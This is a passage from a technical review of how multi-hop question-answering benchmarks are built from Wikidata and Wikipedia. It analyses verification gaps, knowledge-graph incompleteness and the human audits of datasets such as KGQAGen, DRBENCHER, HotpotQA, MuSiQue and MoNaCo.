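Ji and colleagues have a model review the question, plan and answers together. One of the examples it learns from pairs the question "Which Nobel Prize in Literature laureates were born in Japan?" with the answers Yasunari Kawabata and Kenzaburo Oe. The example is labelled valid, but the list leaves out Kazuo Ishiguro, who was born in Nagasaki and won in 2017. The explanation describes the answers as "the expected Japanese laureates", which replaces place of birth with nationality. The invalid examples have much more obvious faults, such as a list of footballers in answer to a question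 about teams. A model that learns from these examples will probably catch obvious errors but miss subtler ones, such as the change from "born in Japan" to "Japanese".

In all three projects, the same model writes and checks the question: GPT-5-mini for Ji and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash for Chenene and colleagues, and gpt-oss-120b for Lee and colleagues. If a model words "found in taxon" as "produced by", it may well accept that wording when it checks. Lee and colleagues suggest using a judge from a different model family, which should help with errors that the two families don't share.

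Filtering out senseless plans before the wording step also helps keep invented connections out of the question. The plan about award nominees and albums that Ji and colleagues rejected never connected the two. To write a fluent question from it, a model would have to make up a connection, such as that the nominees recorded the albums.

### Deliberate vagueness

Some questions are vague by accident. Lee and colleagues give "hosted the 1964 Olympics" as an example of a specific clue, but without "Summer" or "Winter" it fits two cities, since Tokyo hosted the Summer Games that year and Innsbruck hosted the Winter Games.

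Other generators make clues vague on purpose, because a distinctive name or date lets a solver find the answer with one search. Chenene and colleagues mention DeepDive and WebSailor, two projects that build questions from graphs and blur identifying details. A writer might replace "1986" with "the 1980s", or a circuit's name with "a street circuit".

Blurring a clue can only add answers. Suppose *C* is the set of entities that fit a clue, *C′* is the set that fits its vaguer version, and *T* and *T′* are the answers to the whole question before and after the change. If the question is an intersection of clues, then

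C ⊆ C′ implies T ⊆ T′.

Making a clue vaguer never rules out the original answer, but it can let other answers fit too. A check that the stored answer still fits the question will therefore pass even when that answer is no longer unique.

A small change in wording can leave a question with more than one answer. The two-condition question "How many laps long was the Formula One race at the Circuit de Monaco in 1986?" has one answer, 78. If the writer changes the date to "in the 1980s", ten races fit. Some also had 78 laps, but others had 76 or 77, and the 1984 race stopped after 31 because of rain.

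Chenene and colleagues avoid this by making the question vague in the graph, before the wording step, so that every change has to pass the uniqueness test. They note that uniqueness is hard to certify this way on the open web, where no query can list every answer that fits.

A generator that makes clues vaguer while writing the question could do something similar by replacing the exact clue in the plan with the vaguer one. For example, "in the 1980s" becomes a filter for 1980 to 1989, and rerunning the plan shows how many answers there are. This doesn't work for phrases such as "a famous circuit" or "around that time", because the program would need a definition of "famous" or "around" that solvers share.

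## What a check against the graph proves, and what it misses

When researchers call a generated answer verified, they often mean only that a program ran a query and got that answer. A reader can rely on the answer only if four separate claims hold. Ji and colleagues ask which actors have been in films by both Martin Scorsese and Quentin Tarantino, and for that question the claims are as follows.

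| Claim | What it means here |
|---|---|
| Execution | The plan, run on the snapshot, returns exactly the stored list of actors. |
| Faithfulness | The English question asks for what the plan computes. |
| Truth | The facts the plan used are correct, so every listed actor really was in those films. |
| Completeness | The graph has every relevant fact, so no actor who qualifies is missing. |

Generators use several kinds of check, and each bears on different claims.

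| Check | Claim it tests | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Running the plan or query | Execution | Any problem with the wording or the facts |
| Comparing the query's result with an answer that a language model proposed | Execution, and faithfulness to some extent | Mistakes that the model made in both the question and the query |
| Looking for a fact in Wikipedia | Truth, for the facts checked | Errors that editors copied from Wikipedia, and missing facts |
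| LLM judge | Faithfulness | Whatever the judge misreads |
| Human audit | Any of the four, depending on the instructions | Whatever the instructions leave out |

Completeness is the hardest claim to test, because someone has to look for facts that aren't in the graph.

Even a check that facts are true may cover only some of them. Lee and colleagues compare each clue with the Wikipedia article but don't do the same for the numbers used in the calculation, so they might confirm that a mountain is in the right range and still use the wrong height.

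The team also tested whether the answers depended on the model that removes easy questions. They repeated the filtering with a different model, and the 89 questions that passed both filters had the same stored answers each time. The team takes this as evidence that correctness doesn't depend on the filter. But the program computes the answers before the filtering, and the filter never changes them, so they would have matched even if they were wrong.

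### KGQAGen's answer check

In KGQAGen, the generator that Zhang and colleagues built, a language model proposes the answers itself and writes the question and the query along with them. A program then checks the answers in four steps:

1. It runs the query on Wikidata and compares the result with the proposed answers.
2. If the two sets are equal, it keeps the question.
3. If they differ, a smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, rewrites the query and the program runs it again, up to three times.
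4. If they still differ, it discards the question.

Of 15,451 candidates, 10,787 (70%) passed. The check removed thousands of questions whose queries didn't run or didn't return the proposed answers. For a question that passed, it shows that some query on Wikidata returns those answers, but not that the query means the same as the question, since one model wrote both.

The rewriting step weakens the check further. When the query and the proposed answers disagree, either could be wrong, but KGQAGen always changes the query. If the model left Wes Anderson out of its answers to the Ronan question but its query correctly returned him, KGQAGen would rewrite the correct query and keep the question only if a new version also left him out.

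Each rewrite also adds another chance of an accidental match. If each query for a faulty question had a 5% chance of returning the proposed answers, the chance of at least one match in four independent attempts would be 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%.

GPT-4o-mini isn't given the proposed answers, so it can't simply write a query that returns them. But according to its instructions, the original query returned no results, even though this step also handles queries that returned the wrong ones. The instructions require a query that returns results and uses only essential conditions. A model that follows them will tend to drop conditions, and each dropped condition can let in more answers.

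Most of these looser queries would fail the test described in the method section, which requires the two sets to be equal. But in the error analysis, Zhang and colleagues write that the program checks only whether the sets overlap, and some of the published errors fit that version better.

One question asks who was the father of Wu Yingxiong, was married to Chen Yuanyuan and Empress Zhang, and led the Revolt of the Three Feudatories in 17th-century China. The answer is the general Wu Sangui, but the stored answer list also includes the Kangxi Emperor, who put down the revolt, and the Qing dynasty. The model is unlikely to have proposed a dynasty as somebody's father. More likely, a query without the family conditions returned every participant in the revolt, and the program stored them all because Wu Sangui was among them. Another question asks which owner of the Shroud of Turin was a dynastic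 house. The stored list has four owners, but only the House of Savoy fits.

Both questions come from the team's audit of 300 finished questions, 11 of which were found faulty. Two contained their own answer, and two inherited a labelling error from Wikidata. The other seven had invented relations or wrong or incomplete answers. One of those seven treats the politician Ricardo Jiménez Oreamuno as the architect of Costa Rica's national stadium. The query returned his name, so either Wikidata has a false statement or the query used a looser relation than the question, and the check can't show which.

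Zhang and colleagues plan to reject questions that contain their answer, put stricter limits on properties and types, and search for the full set of valid answers. Having a different model write a second query from the question alone would also help. If that query returned a different answer, a person could look at the question, the original answer and both queries.

### What a missing fact does to an answer

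No query can reveal a fact that the graph lacks. Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues (2023), in *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases*, a survey, compare an actual graph K with an ideal graph Kⁱ that has every true fact about its subject. K is complete for a query σ if both graphs return the same results. Otherwise, its *recall* is the share of the ideal results that it returns:

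Recall = |σ(K)| / |σ(Kⁱ)|.

If Marie Curie won 37 awards and a graph lists two, its recall for her awards is 2/37, or about 5%.

The effect of a missing fact depends on the plan. For example, a small graph might cover four films directed by Christopher Nolan: *Inception*, *Interstellar*, *Dunkirk* and *Oppenheimer*. Hans Zimmer scored the first three, and Ludwig Göransson scored *Oppenheimer*, but the graph is missing the fact that Zimmer scored *Interstellar*.

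| Plan | Correct result | Result without the fact |
|---|---|---|
| Intersection: films Nolan directed and Zimmer scored | *Inception*, *Interstellar*, *Dunkirk* | *Inception*, *Dunkirk* |
| Join: actors in the films Zimmer scored | includes Matthew McConaughey | leaves out McConaughey |
| Union: films Nolan directed or Zimmer scored | all four | all four |
| Difference: Nolan's films that Zimmer did not score | *Oppenheimer* | *Interstellar*, *Oppenheimer* |
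| Composers who scored at least three of the films | Zimmer | nobody |
| Composers who scored fewer than three | Göransson | Göransson, Zimmer |
| Number of the films that Zimmer scored | 3 | 2 |

In a join, union or intersection, an entity enters the result only because certain facts are present. Deleting facts can remove entities but never add any. If every fact in K is true, then a plan P made only of these operations satisfies

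P(K) ⊆ P(Kⁱ).

The union in the table survived only because a second fact, that Nolan directed *Interstellar*, kept the film in the result.

A set difference keeps an entity when the graph has no fact placing it in the subtracted set, so a gap in the graph looks the same as a real "no". Filters with a negative condition, such as "has never won an Academy Award", have the same weakness, as do counts with an upper limit, such as "fewer than three" or "exactly two". A superlative can also return the wrong entity. Razniewski and colleagues give the example of asking which astronomer discovered the most planets when Geoffrey Marcy is missing from the graph.

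A uniqueness test also depends on what is absent from the graph, since it passes only if no second entity fits the question. If the graph is missing a fact about a second valid answer, an ambiguous question can look unique, which is probably how the Monaco question passed its tests. Gaps in the graph can therefore cause false results in the uniqueness test even when a generator uses only joins and intersections.

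Under the *closed-world assumption*, any statement not in the graph is false, while under the *open-world assumption* it is unknown. A plan that includes a set difference relies on the closed-world assumption. Under a strict open-world reading, a query for Nobel Peace Prize winners who are not US citizens would have to return nothing, because any winner's US citizenship could be missing from the graph.

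A compromise is to assume that if the graph has at least one value for a property, it has them all. This works well for birthplaces, since people have only one, but it is riskier for awards, spouses and cast lists, which many multi-hop questions depend on.

### Who has worked with both Scorsese and Tarantino?

The plan for the Scorsese and Tarantino question is to find the casts of each director's films and intersect them. Ji and colleagues publish seven names as the final answer. The table compares these names with the actors' filmographies and adds five people who are not on the list.

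| Actor | Scorsese film | Tarantino film | On the published list? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robert De Niro | *Taxi Driver* | *Jackie Brown* | yes |
| Leonardo DiCaprio | *The Departed* | *Django Unchained* | yes |
| Harvey Keitel | *Mean Streets* | *Reservoir Dogs* | yes |
| Jonah Hill | *The Wolf of Wall Street* | *Django Unchained* | yes |
| Margot Robbie | *The Wolf of Wall Street* | *Once Upon a Time in Hollywood* | yes |
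| Brad Pitt | *The Audition*, a short | *Inglourious Basterds* | yes |
| Ray Liotta | *Goodfellas* | none | yes |
| Samuel L. Jackson | *Goodfellas* | *Pulp Fiction* | no |
| Al Pacino | *The Irishman* | *Once Upon a Time in Hollywood* | no |
| David Carradine | *Boxcar Bertha* | *Kill Bill* | no |
| Rosanna Arquette | *After Hours* | *Pulp Fiction* | no |
| Steve Buscemi | a segment of *New York Stories* | *Reservoir Dogs* | no |

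Liotta doesn't belong, since he never appeared in a film that Tarantino directed. Jackson, Pacino, Carradine and Arquette all belong. Jackson has only a small part in *Goodfellas*, but so does Hill in *Django Unchained*, and Hill is on the list.

Whether Pitt and Buscemi belong on the list depends on what counts as a Scorsese film. Pitt's only Scorsese film is a short that promoted casinos, and Buscemi's is an anthology that Scorsese made with two other directors. If only full-length films by Scorsese alone count, five of the seven published names are right and at least nine people belong. If shorts and segments count too, six are right and at least eleven belong. Either way, the list has little more than half of the correct names. Razniewski and colleagues note that an ideal graph is well defined only where the category is. One of their examples is whether a count of a country's islands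 should include rocks.

Gaps in Wikidata could explain the missing names but not Liotta, because this plan uses only joins and an intersection. Such a plan can produce a false name only if the graph has a false fact or if someone made a mistake in running the plan or preparing the table. Gaps also seem unlikely to explain why Jackson and Pacino are missing, since both are well-known cast members of very famous films. A mistake outside the graph is therefore more likely, though only running the plan again on the same snapshot could settle it.

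### How much of Wikidata is missing or wrong

*Predicting Completeness in Knowledge Bases* (2016) notes that the completeness of large knowledge graphs has had less attention than their correctness. *Non-Parametric Class Completeness Estimators for Collaborative Knowledge Graphs* (2019) says that Wikidata's gaps are hard to measure because so many people add data independently.

The available figures are mostly for single properties, and they vary widely. *Wikidata as a seed for Web Extraction* (2024) found that 29% of 223,281 Wikidata items linked to the music database MusicBrainz had no value for "sex or gender". It estimates that a program could extract about 7.5 million facts for Wikidata from 54 websites.

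*Demand-Weighted Completeness Prediction for a Knowledge Base* (2018) cites a finding that in 2016 Wikidata gave the father of only 2% of the people it covered. Most of the missing fathers are probably not notable enough to have an item. The paper argues for measuring completeness against the queries people make. For a question generator, this means checking the completeness of the properties its plans use. The 98% gap in "father" matters a lot for a plan that looks for grandchildren but doesn't affect one that looks for film directors.

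A small test in *GOFAI meets Generative AI* (2025) shows why a fact's absence from Wikidata is not evidence that it is false. The researchers had language models extract facts and looked up 76 of them in Wikidata. Only 36 matched exactly, and 13 were missing. None of the nine facts about who influenced whom matched, because Wikidata covers influence poorly. Another 26 appeared to contradict Wikidata, but in 24 of them the program had matched a name to the wrong item. An automatic check can therefore reject many good facts.

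One way to estimate what the graph is missing is to look for signs that a list is complete, such as a popular subject or a number of values that has not changed over several versions of the graph. Razniewski and colleagues report that a method combining such signs had F1 scores of 90% to 100% for nine of the ten relations tested. The exception was "spouse", because it is hard to predict whether someone has had more spouses than the graph lists.

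The other way is to use a statistical method that ecologists developed for counting animals. It treats each edit as a random sighting of an entity. If D is the number of entities that the graph has in a class, n is the number sighted in some period, and f₁ is the number sighted exactly once, the estimated true total is

N = D / (1 − f₁/n).

If a graph lists 900 members of a class, and edits touched 400 of them but 40 only once, the estimated total is 900 / (1 − 40/400) = 1,000, so about 100 are missing. In tests on Wikidata, estimates of this kind converged to the true total for five of eight classes. Where a source gives an official total, a generator can compare it with the number of names in the answer.

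Error rates also differ by property. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), a study that estimates the size of language models from the obscure facts they can recall, includes an audit of 557 questions that came from Wikidata. The audit led to 119 changes. Most were to ambiguous questions, such as the year "Putnam" was founded, and four corrected facts. About 120 web searches along the way gave these rough rates for little-known entities:

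| Property | Confirmed on the web | Typical problem |
|---|---|---|
| Mouth of a river | 100% | |
| Year of founding | about 95% | |
| Founder | 75% | names an organisation and not a person |
| Creator of a sculpture | about 70% | names the foundry that cast the bronze |
| Screenwriter | 50% | includes people credited only for the story |
| Headquarters | 25% | out of date |

With about 120 searches spread over all the properties, each rate is based on perhaps a dozen cases, so the true rate for headquarters could easily be 10% or 50% rather than 25%. The ordering is still plausible, because companies move but the place where a river ends rarely changes.

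The risk of error grows with each fact in a chain. If each of three facts has an independent 95% chance of being right, all three are right 86% of the time. Some facts are also disputed. The audit found places in Crimea and the Spratly Islands that Wikidata lists under one country and other sources list under another.

Errors in types can be just as damaging, because plans use types to select candidate entities. Zhao and Takeda (2025), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Semantic Inconsistencies in Wikidata's Classification Hierarchy*, confirmed misclassified entities and overly broad subclass links in several areas of Wikidata. One of KGQAGen's faulty questions, for example, asks which company makes a certain product for measuring flow, but the "product" in Wikidata is flow measurement, which is a task.

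Missing qualifiers also cause errors. *Traceable LLM-based validation of statements in knowledge graphs* (2024) cites an estimate that 0.24% of statements, more than a million, give one of several values for a property and lack a qualifier that Wikidata's rules require. If the missing qualifier is an end date, a plan can return a former office-holder as a current one.

### What the human audits measured

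People can find all these kinds of errors, but only if they are told to look for them. Reviewers were asked to check for different things in the published audits of KGQAGen, Ji and colleagues' DeepAmbigQA, and Lee and colleagues' DRBENCHER.

| | KGQAGen | DeepAmbigQA | DRBENCHER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions checked | 300 of 10,787 | 90 without an ambiguous name, 90 with one | all 354 |
| Result | 96.3% correct (289) | 91.6% and 91.2% correct | 75.7% valid (268) |
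| Judges | two per question, who discussed disagreements | three, with scores averaged | two per question, then the first author |
| What they judged | the answer and the clarity of the question | whether the listed entities fit | the hidden entity and the clarity of the question |

Sampling error is about two percentage points either way for KGQAGen and about six for each half of DeepAmbigQA, but the differences in method matter more.

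Ji and colleagues describe their scores as entity-level, which suggests that 91.6% of individual names were correct. Questions without an ambiguous name have 8.8 answers on average. If errors were independent, the share of lists with every name right would be

0.916^8.8 ≈ 0.46.

This is only an illustration. Errors probably cluster in certain questions, and the lists vary in length, both of which would raise the share. The instructions to annotators also point to a different reading. They ask for a single verdict on each list, which counts as correct only if every entity in it fits. They also refer to "some sample answers", so annotators may not have seen whole lists. The possible readings give very different results:

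| What the 91.6% refers to | Accuracy per name | Full lists with every name right |
|---|---|---|
| Individual names | 91.6% | 46% |
| Samples of three names | 97.1% | 77% |
| Full lists | 99.0% | 91.6% |

The number of names in a sample is an assumption here, based on a three-name list in one of the worked examples.

None of these readings covers missing names. Ji and colleagues write that the audit was meant to ensure that answers were accurate and complete, but the instructions don't include searching for omissions. In the worked example, the question is which actors have been in both a Harry Potter film and a Marvel Cinematic Universe film. The list of Kenneth Branagh, David Bradley and Toby Jones is marked correct, although it omits Rhys Ifans, who was in *Harry Potter and the Deathly Hallows – Part 1* and *Spider-Man: No Way Home*. By this standard, the Scorsese and Tarantino list would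 fail because it includes Liotta, but would pass without him even though Jackson and Pacino are missing.

For questions with an ambiguous name, annotators judged only whether each entity the name could mean leads to at least one answer. The 91.2% is therefore a score for the list of possible entities, and an entity can pass even if most of its stored answers are wrong.

Lee and colleagues applied a broader standard, which partly explains their lower score. They counted a question as invalid if its clues were ambiguous or overstated a relation, even if the calculation was right. Of the 86 errors, 30 (35%) came from outdated or incorrect data. Without those errors, 84% of the questions would be valid. The finance questions would improve most, from 66% to 88%, but their figures come largely from company filings, so they are weak evidence about Wikidata.

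The annotators often disagreed, too. They gave the same verdict on 76% of the 159 questions that two people judged, which sounds high until one allows for chance. *Krippendorff's alpha* does this by comparing the observed disagreement with the disagreement expected if the verdicts were shuffled at random:

α = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement.

The observed disagreement was 24%. If about 78% of the verdicts were "correct", randomly shuffled verdicts would disagree about 34% of the time, so α is about 1 − 0.24/0.34, or 0.30. An α of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Lee and colleagues cite 0.667 as the minimum for relying on such labels without a further check, so the first author reviewed every question and made the final decision. Only about a tenth of the disagreements were about outdated data, so the count for outdated data should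 be more reliable than the counts for ambiguity or overstated clues.

DRBENCHER's filter for difficulty may lower its score further. It discards questions when a model's answers match the stored answer too often. If the stored answer is wrong, a model that solves the question properly will not match it, so the filter keeps the question. Suppose 1,000 candidates include 50 with a wrong stored answer. If the filter removes 80% of the good questions and none of the bad ones, it leaves 190 good and 50 bad. The filter alone has lowered the share of valid questions from 95% to 79%. KGQAGen had no such filter, so its 96% and DRBENCHER's 76% would not be comparable even if the judges had followed the same instructions.

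Annotators for DRBENCHER also saw the stored answer and the steps that led to it, which can make a plausible mistake easy to accept. Hiding the answer and having people work it out themselves would be a stricter test. The experts who tested KQA Pro searched for answers by hand, but in the same graph the program had used. Their close agreement with the stored answers therefore supports execution and faithfulness but does not test truth or completeness. A fuller audit would let people use any source and ask them to list every answer they could find.

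### Snapshots and reruns

A fact can be true when an editor adds it and become false later. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* gives the example of the streaming company Roku, which moved its headquarters from Los Gatos to San Jose in 2019. Wikidata still listed the old location at the time of the audit.

A snapshot settles the execution claim permanently, but it also preserves every error and gap in that copy of the graph. Adding the snapshot's date to the question, as in "As of February 2026, which directors have worked with Saoirse Ronan on two or more films?", keeps later events from making the answer wrong. The date doesn't help if the graph was already out of date when the snapshot was taken, as in Roku's case.

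Zhang and colleagues suggest rerunning the stored queries from time to time as Wikidata changes. This takes very little work, but an answer can change for several reasons, and some changes in the world do not affect the answer.

| What happened | What the rerun returns | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| An actor made another film that qualifies | a longer list | update the answer and its date |
| An editor added a cast member who was missing | a longer list | correct the answer, which was never complete |
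| A vandal deleted a cast member | a shorter list | keep the old answer |
| Editors moved the data to another property | nothing | rewrite the query |
| A company moved and nobody edited its item | the same answer | find the error some other way |

Dates can help distinguish the first two cases. If the film behind a new name came out after the snapshot, the old answer was right when the program stored it. If the film is older, the answer was incomplete from the start, and other answers that depend on the same cast list may be too.

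If a question is supposed to have one answer, a rerun should also repeat the search for a second match. Editors may have added a missing fact to Wikidata that makes another entity match, and a program that only checks whether the query still returns the stored answer will miss the new match.

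## How people write multi-hop questions by hand

A program that generates questions from a knowledge graph can ask only about relations the graph records, and checking the questions can't add missing facts. Partly for this reason, Yang and colleagues built HotpotQA in 2018 by paying people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to write questions from Wikipedia text. The main difficulty for people writing from text is making sure that each question needs every step and has only one answer.

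### HotpotQA: questions from two linked paragraphs

In early trials, workers who received an arbitrary set of paragraphs usually found it hard to write a sensible question that needed all of them. Yang and colleagues therefore had a program choose the paragraphs:

1. The program collected the hyperlinks in the first paragraph of every article in a copy of English Wikipedia from October 2017.
2. It picked a linked pair of articles at random, but the link had to lead to a page from a set that the team had chosen by hand. This kept out countries, for example, because many articles link to a country without having much else in common with it.
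3. A worker read the first paragraphs of both articles and wrote a question that needed both.
4. The same worker marked the sentences that led to the answer.

For about a quarter of the questions, the program instead took two items from one of 42 lists, such as the world's highest mountains, and the worker wrote a question comparing them. Some of these had to be yes/no questions. A reader can answer "Is Iron Maiden or AC/DC from the UK?" using only the article on Iron Maiden, but needs both articles to answer whether the two bands come from the same country.

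The finished dataset has 112,779 questions. The marked sentences, called *supporting facts*, let researchers check whether a model finds the right evidence as well as the right answer. In the easier of two test settings, the model gets the two original paragraphs mixed with eight others on similar subjects.

The paper's opening example asks for the earlier band of the member of the rock band Mother Love Bone who died shortly before the album *Apple* came out. The paragraph on Mother Love Bone identifies him as Andrew Wood, and the paragraph on the album *Return to Olympus* gives his earlier band, Malfunkshun. The worker marked five supporting sentences across the two paragraphs. But the second paragraph also mentions that Wood was "later of Mother Love Bone" and died in 1990, so a solver can answer from it alone. Ho and colleagues later wrote their conditions on article summaries to block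 such overlaps.

Yang and colleagues knew that some workers wrote questions with only one real step. The bonuses probably encouraged this, because they went to the workers who wrote the most questions, either in total or per hour. Yang and colleagues sampled the work of the most productive writers, and if most of a writer's sampled questions had only one real step, they moved all of that writer's questions into an easy training set, which held 18,089 questions. In a sample of 100 of the remaining harder questions, they judged that about 6% needed only one of the two paragraphs.

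### Why many HotpotQA questions need only one paragraph

*Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning* (Min, Wallace and colleagues, 2019) found that many questions written to be multi-hop can be answered without multi-hop reasoning. A single-hop model, which read each of the ten paragraphs separately, scored 67 F1, within three points of the best models of the time. Graduate students scored 82 F1 when one of the two paragraphs each question was written from was hidden, compared with 87 for students who saw all ten.

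To find out why, the team sorted 100 questions of the bridge type, in which one paragraph leads to the other.

| What the team found | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The question needs both paragraphs | 27% | In which city is the university where Ralph Hefferline taught psychology? |
| Only one of the ten paragraphs describes the right kind of thing | 35% | What is the former name of the animal that a certain reserve protects? |
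| Part of the question is enough | 26% | Which industrialist, known as the father of modern American shipbuilding, founded Kaiser Ventures? |
| One sentence has everything | 8% | When did Poison release a certain album? |
| The stored answer is wrong or ambiguous | 4% | |

The animal is the bonobo, and no other paragraph in the set is about an animal, so a solver doesn't need to know what the reserve protects. Kaiser Ventures had one founder, so the clue about shipbuilding is unnecessary.

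The third and fourth rows, which don't depend on the extra paragraphs, together cover 34% of bridge questions. Bridge questions make up roughly three quarters of the dataset, so that is about a quarter of all questions, or four times what Yang and colleagues estimated. They may have judged whether a question mentioned facts from both paragraphs, as the Kaiser question does, rather than whether a solver could ignore some of those facts.

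Better distractors might make the 35% of questions in the second row require more than one hop. Min and colleagues searched Wikipedia for paragraphs that would fool their model, and its score fell from 67 to 47. After they retrained the model on paragraphs chosen the same way, its score rose to 60.

Workers who see only two paragraphs also can't tell whether another answer elsewhere fits their question. Sharifymoghaddam, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *CMASS*, moved 204 HotpotQA bridge questions onto a collection of 553 million web documents and had AI agents look for rival answers before a person reviewed each question. They narrowed 47 questions (23%) by adding a qualifier and corrected the wording of 13 more. The 204 include only the questions they kept, so the share with problems was probably higher at the start.

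### MuSiQue: joining single-step questions

In *MuSiQue* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2021), a program combined existing questions into multi-step ones, and workers only had to word the result.

The program started from five datasets of single-step questions about English Wikipedia. It looked for pairs in which the answer to one question is a name that appears in the other:

- Who was the first President of Namibia? Sam Nujoma.
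- Who succeeded Sam Nujoma? Hifikepunye Pohamba.

Joining them gives "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?" The program joined more pairs in the same way to build chains and branching structures of two to four steps.

A join like this can easily leave a shortcut. Suppose a model gets each step right with probability *p* when it has the earlier answers, and can get the last step right without them with probability *r*. If the steps are independent, working through all *k* of them succeeds with probability at most pᵏ. Skipping to the end succeeds with probability *r*, however long the chain is. Trivedi and colleagues therefore wanted questions for which

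r < pᵏ.

A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will get all four steps of a question right about 66% of the time (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66). If it can guess the last step correctly 70% of the time, it scores higher by guessing than by working through the other three.

The filter estimates how easily a model can skip a step. Let *M* be a trained model, *C* the paragraphs it can read, *qᵢ* a single-step question with answer *aᵢ*, and *qᵢ* without *aⱼ* the same question with the earlier answer blanked out. A multi-hop question passes if

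- M(qᵢ without aⱼ, C) ≠ aᵢ for every step *i* that depends on a step *j*, and
- M(qᵢ, no text) ≠ aᵢ for every step *i*.

In the Namibian example, the first condition requires that a model given the paragraphs and the question "Who succeeded ___?" fail to find Pohamba. If the text describes only one succession, the model will find him and the program will reject the pair. Under the second condition, a model must not be able to answer from memory. For simplicity, the team applied this condition only to the first question of each pair.

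The test models were two copies of Longformer, a 2020 language model that can read long texts. The program tested them on questions they had not trained on and scored their answers from 0 to 1 by overlap with the correct one. An opening question passed if the average score was below 0.5. A second question passed if the score was at most 0.25, or if it was at most 0.75 and the models had failed to pick out exactly the right paragraph. Trivedi and colleagues chose these limits by reading sample predictions. Stricter limits would remove more shortcuts but leave fewer questions.

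About 75% of the opening questions passed, but only 26.5% of the second questions did. A model could answer nearly three quarters of the second questions without the name that was supposed to connect them to the first. This is a good reason to distrust datasets that join steps without such a test.

The team also built a version without the filter, on which a model that reads only one paragraph scored 59, compared with 32 on the filtered version. The gap is large, though some of it may come from wording, because a language model worded the unfiltered questions and people worded the filtered ones. The filter also catches only the shortcuts that its own models could find. Deletion tests by Tao and colleagues show that current models still answer most MuSiQue questions correctly after the evidence for a step is deleted.

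Each question comes with 20 paragraphs, and the extra ones, called distractors, are the source paragraphs of other single-step questions. When the team drew distractors from all of Wikipedia instead, a model could often pick out the right paragraphs without seeing the question.

### Rewording and unanswerable twins

Seventeen workers, chosen from 100 who took a trial task, turned the chains into questions. Each worker saw the single-step questions with their paragraphs and first checked that the linking names referred to the same thing. In 8% of cases they didn't, and the team dropped the chain. Otherwise the worker wrote one question that used every step and kept the final answer. Workers earned 25 cents for a two-step question, 40 for three steps and 60 for four. The finished dataset has 24,814 questions and cost about $11,000.

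Workers checked the links but not whether the final answer was the only one, so ambiguity in a single-step question carries over to the combined question. One of the paper's examples asks when Napoleon occupied a city that it describes only as the place where a certain woman died, whose daughter introduced the Louis XVI style at court. The daughter is Marie Antoinette, her mother is Maria Theresa, the city is Vienna, and the stored answer is 1805. But Napoleon occupied Vienna again in 1809, so the source question, "When did Napoleon occupy Vienna?", already had two answers.

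Trivedi and colleagues also gave every question an *unanswerable twin*, which has the same wording but a different set of paragraphs. The program picks one step at random and makes sure the answer to that step appears in none of the 20 paragraphs. If it picks the first step of the Namibian question, no paragraph may mention Sam Nujoma. The solver has to recognise that the text doesn't support an answer, and it scores nothing on the pair if it misjudges either version.

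A model that looks only for a plausible name does badly, because the answerable and unanswerable versions of a question look almost the same. The one-paragraph model scored 36 on the ordinary questions and 2 on the pairs. One member of the team judged 50 examples and agreed with the label on 45, so perhaps a tenth of the labels are wrong. Some of the "unanswerable" versions may still contain enough information to answer the question another way.

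### MoNaCo: questions first, then plans

In both datasets, someone had chosen the facts before a worker wrote anything. For *MONACO*, Wolfson, Trivedi and colleagues (2025) wanted questions that people might ask because they don't know the answer. They described 28 imaginary people, or personas, such as a history professor and an amateur chef, and asked workers to write questions that would interest each one and take a long time to answer.

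Workers also received seven random keywords connected with the persona and five sample questions written for unrelated personas, so that they couldn't just paraphrase the samples. They saw no answers or evidence, which should keep them from writing a question around a fact in front of them. The 24 writers produced 1,851 questions, and 1,315 passed all later checks.

One question, slightly reworded, is "Do people in the Midwest support same-sex marriage more than people in the Deep South?" A second worker broke it into numbered steps, where "#1" stands for the result of step 1. Steps 1 and 4 below come from the paper, and the others are a reconstruction using its operators.

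| Step | Instruction | Who does it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Midwestern US states | a worker | 12 states |
| 2 | support for same-sex marriage in #1 | workers, one question per state | 12 percentages |
| 3 | average of #2 | the program | one number |
| 4 | states in the Deep South | a worker | 5 states |
| 5 | support for same-sex marriage in #4 | workers, one question per state | 5 percentages |
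| 6 | average of #5 | the program | one number |
| 7 | whether #3 is higher than #6 | the program | yes or no |

After a worker lists the Midwestern states, the program puts each name into step 2 and sends out 12 questions, such as how many people in Ohio support same-sex marriage. Other workers look up the answers in English Wikipedia and record the page, the section and the sentence or table column. With 12 states in one region and 5 in the other, people answer 19 questions, including the two that ask for the states in each region. None of these questions is hard, and the program does the remaining steps.

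The program has 31 operators. One sends a question to a worker, and the other 30 filter, sort, combine, count or calculate. Several match the set operations that Ji and colleagues use, and others, such as median and percentage, go beyond them. MoNaCo's plans are therefore executable too, but people look up the facts in Wikipedia instead of a query retrieving them from a graph. Wolfson and colleagues expect about 16% of the answers to change every year and another 34% every few years. To update them, the team can rerun the calculations for free but has to pay for every lookup again.

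MoNaCo's annotators write the question before the plan, so the plan may not match the question. The plan above gives North Dakota as much weight as Illinois, which has about 16 times as many people, even though the question is about people. Weighting the averages by population would match the question better, but it would take 17 more lookups.

The paper's list of operators also has an error that would affect step 7. It pairs the instruction "is higher than" with a function called `less_than`, and swaps the other comparisons in the same way. The error is probably only in the printed list, because the team checked all the final answers by hand, and a swap in the program would have reversed the answer to every question of this kind.

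### How the MoNaCo team checked the answers

On average, a question led to 66.5 intermediate questions and needed evidence from 43 pages, although the medians were 23 and 12. A question about the leaders of European political parties drew on 719 pages. The dataset had 90,773 intermediate questions in total, so Wolfson and colleagues needed checks that didn't require an expert to read everything.

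One team member reviewed every question and plan and corrected 14% of the plans, mostly because a worker had broken the format's rules or included a step with no answer in Wikipedia.

For short answers, the team had GPT-4o answer the same question and judge whether its answer agreed with the worker's. If the two differed, other workers answered one at a time until two answers matched. This should catch careless mistakes, but not errors in Wikipedia that both the worker and the model rely on.

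At least two workers answered each question that called for a list. For lists A and B, the program calculated

overlap = |A ∩ B| / max(|A|, |B|),

and accepted the pair if the overlap was above 0.77 and the lengths differed by less than 25% of the longer list. Otherwise it asked another worker. The names on both lists then became the gold answer.

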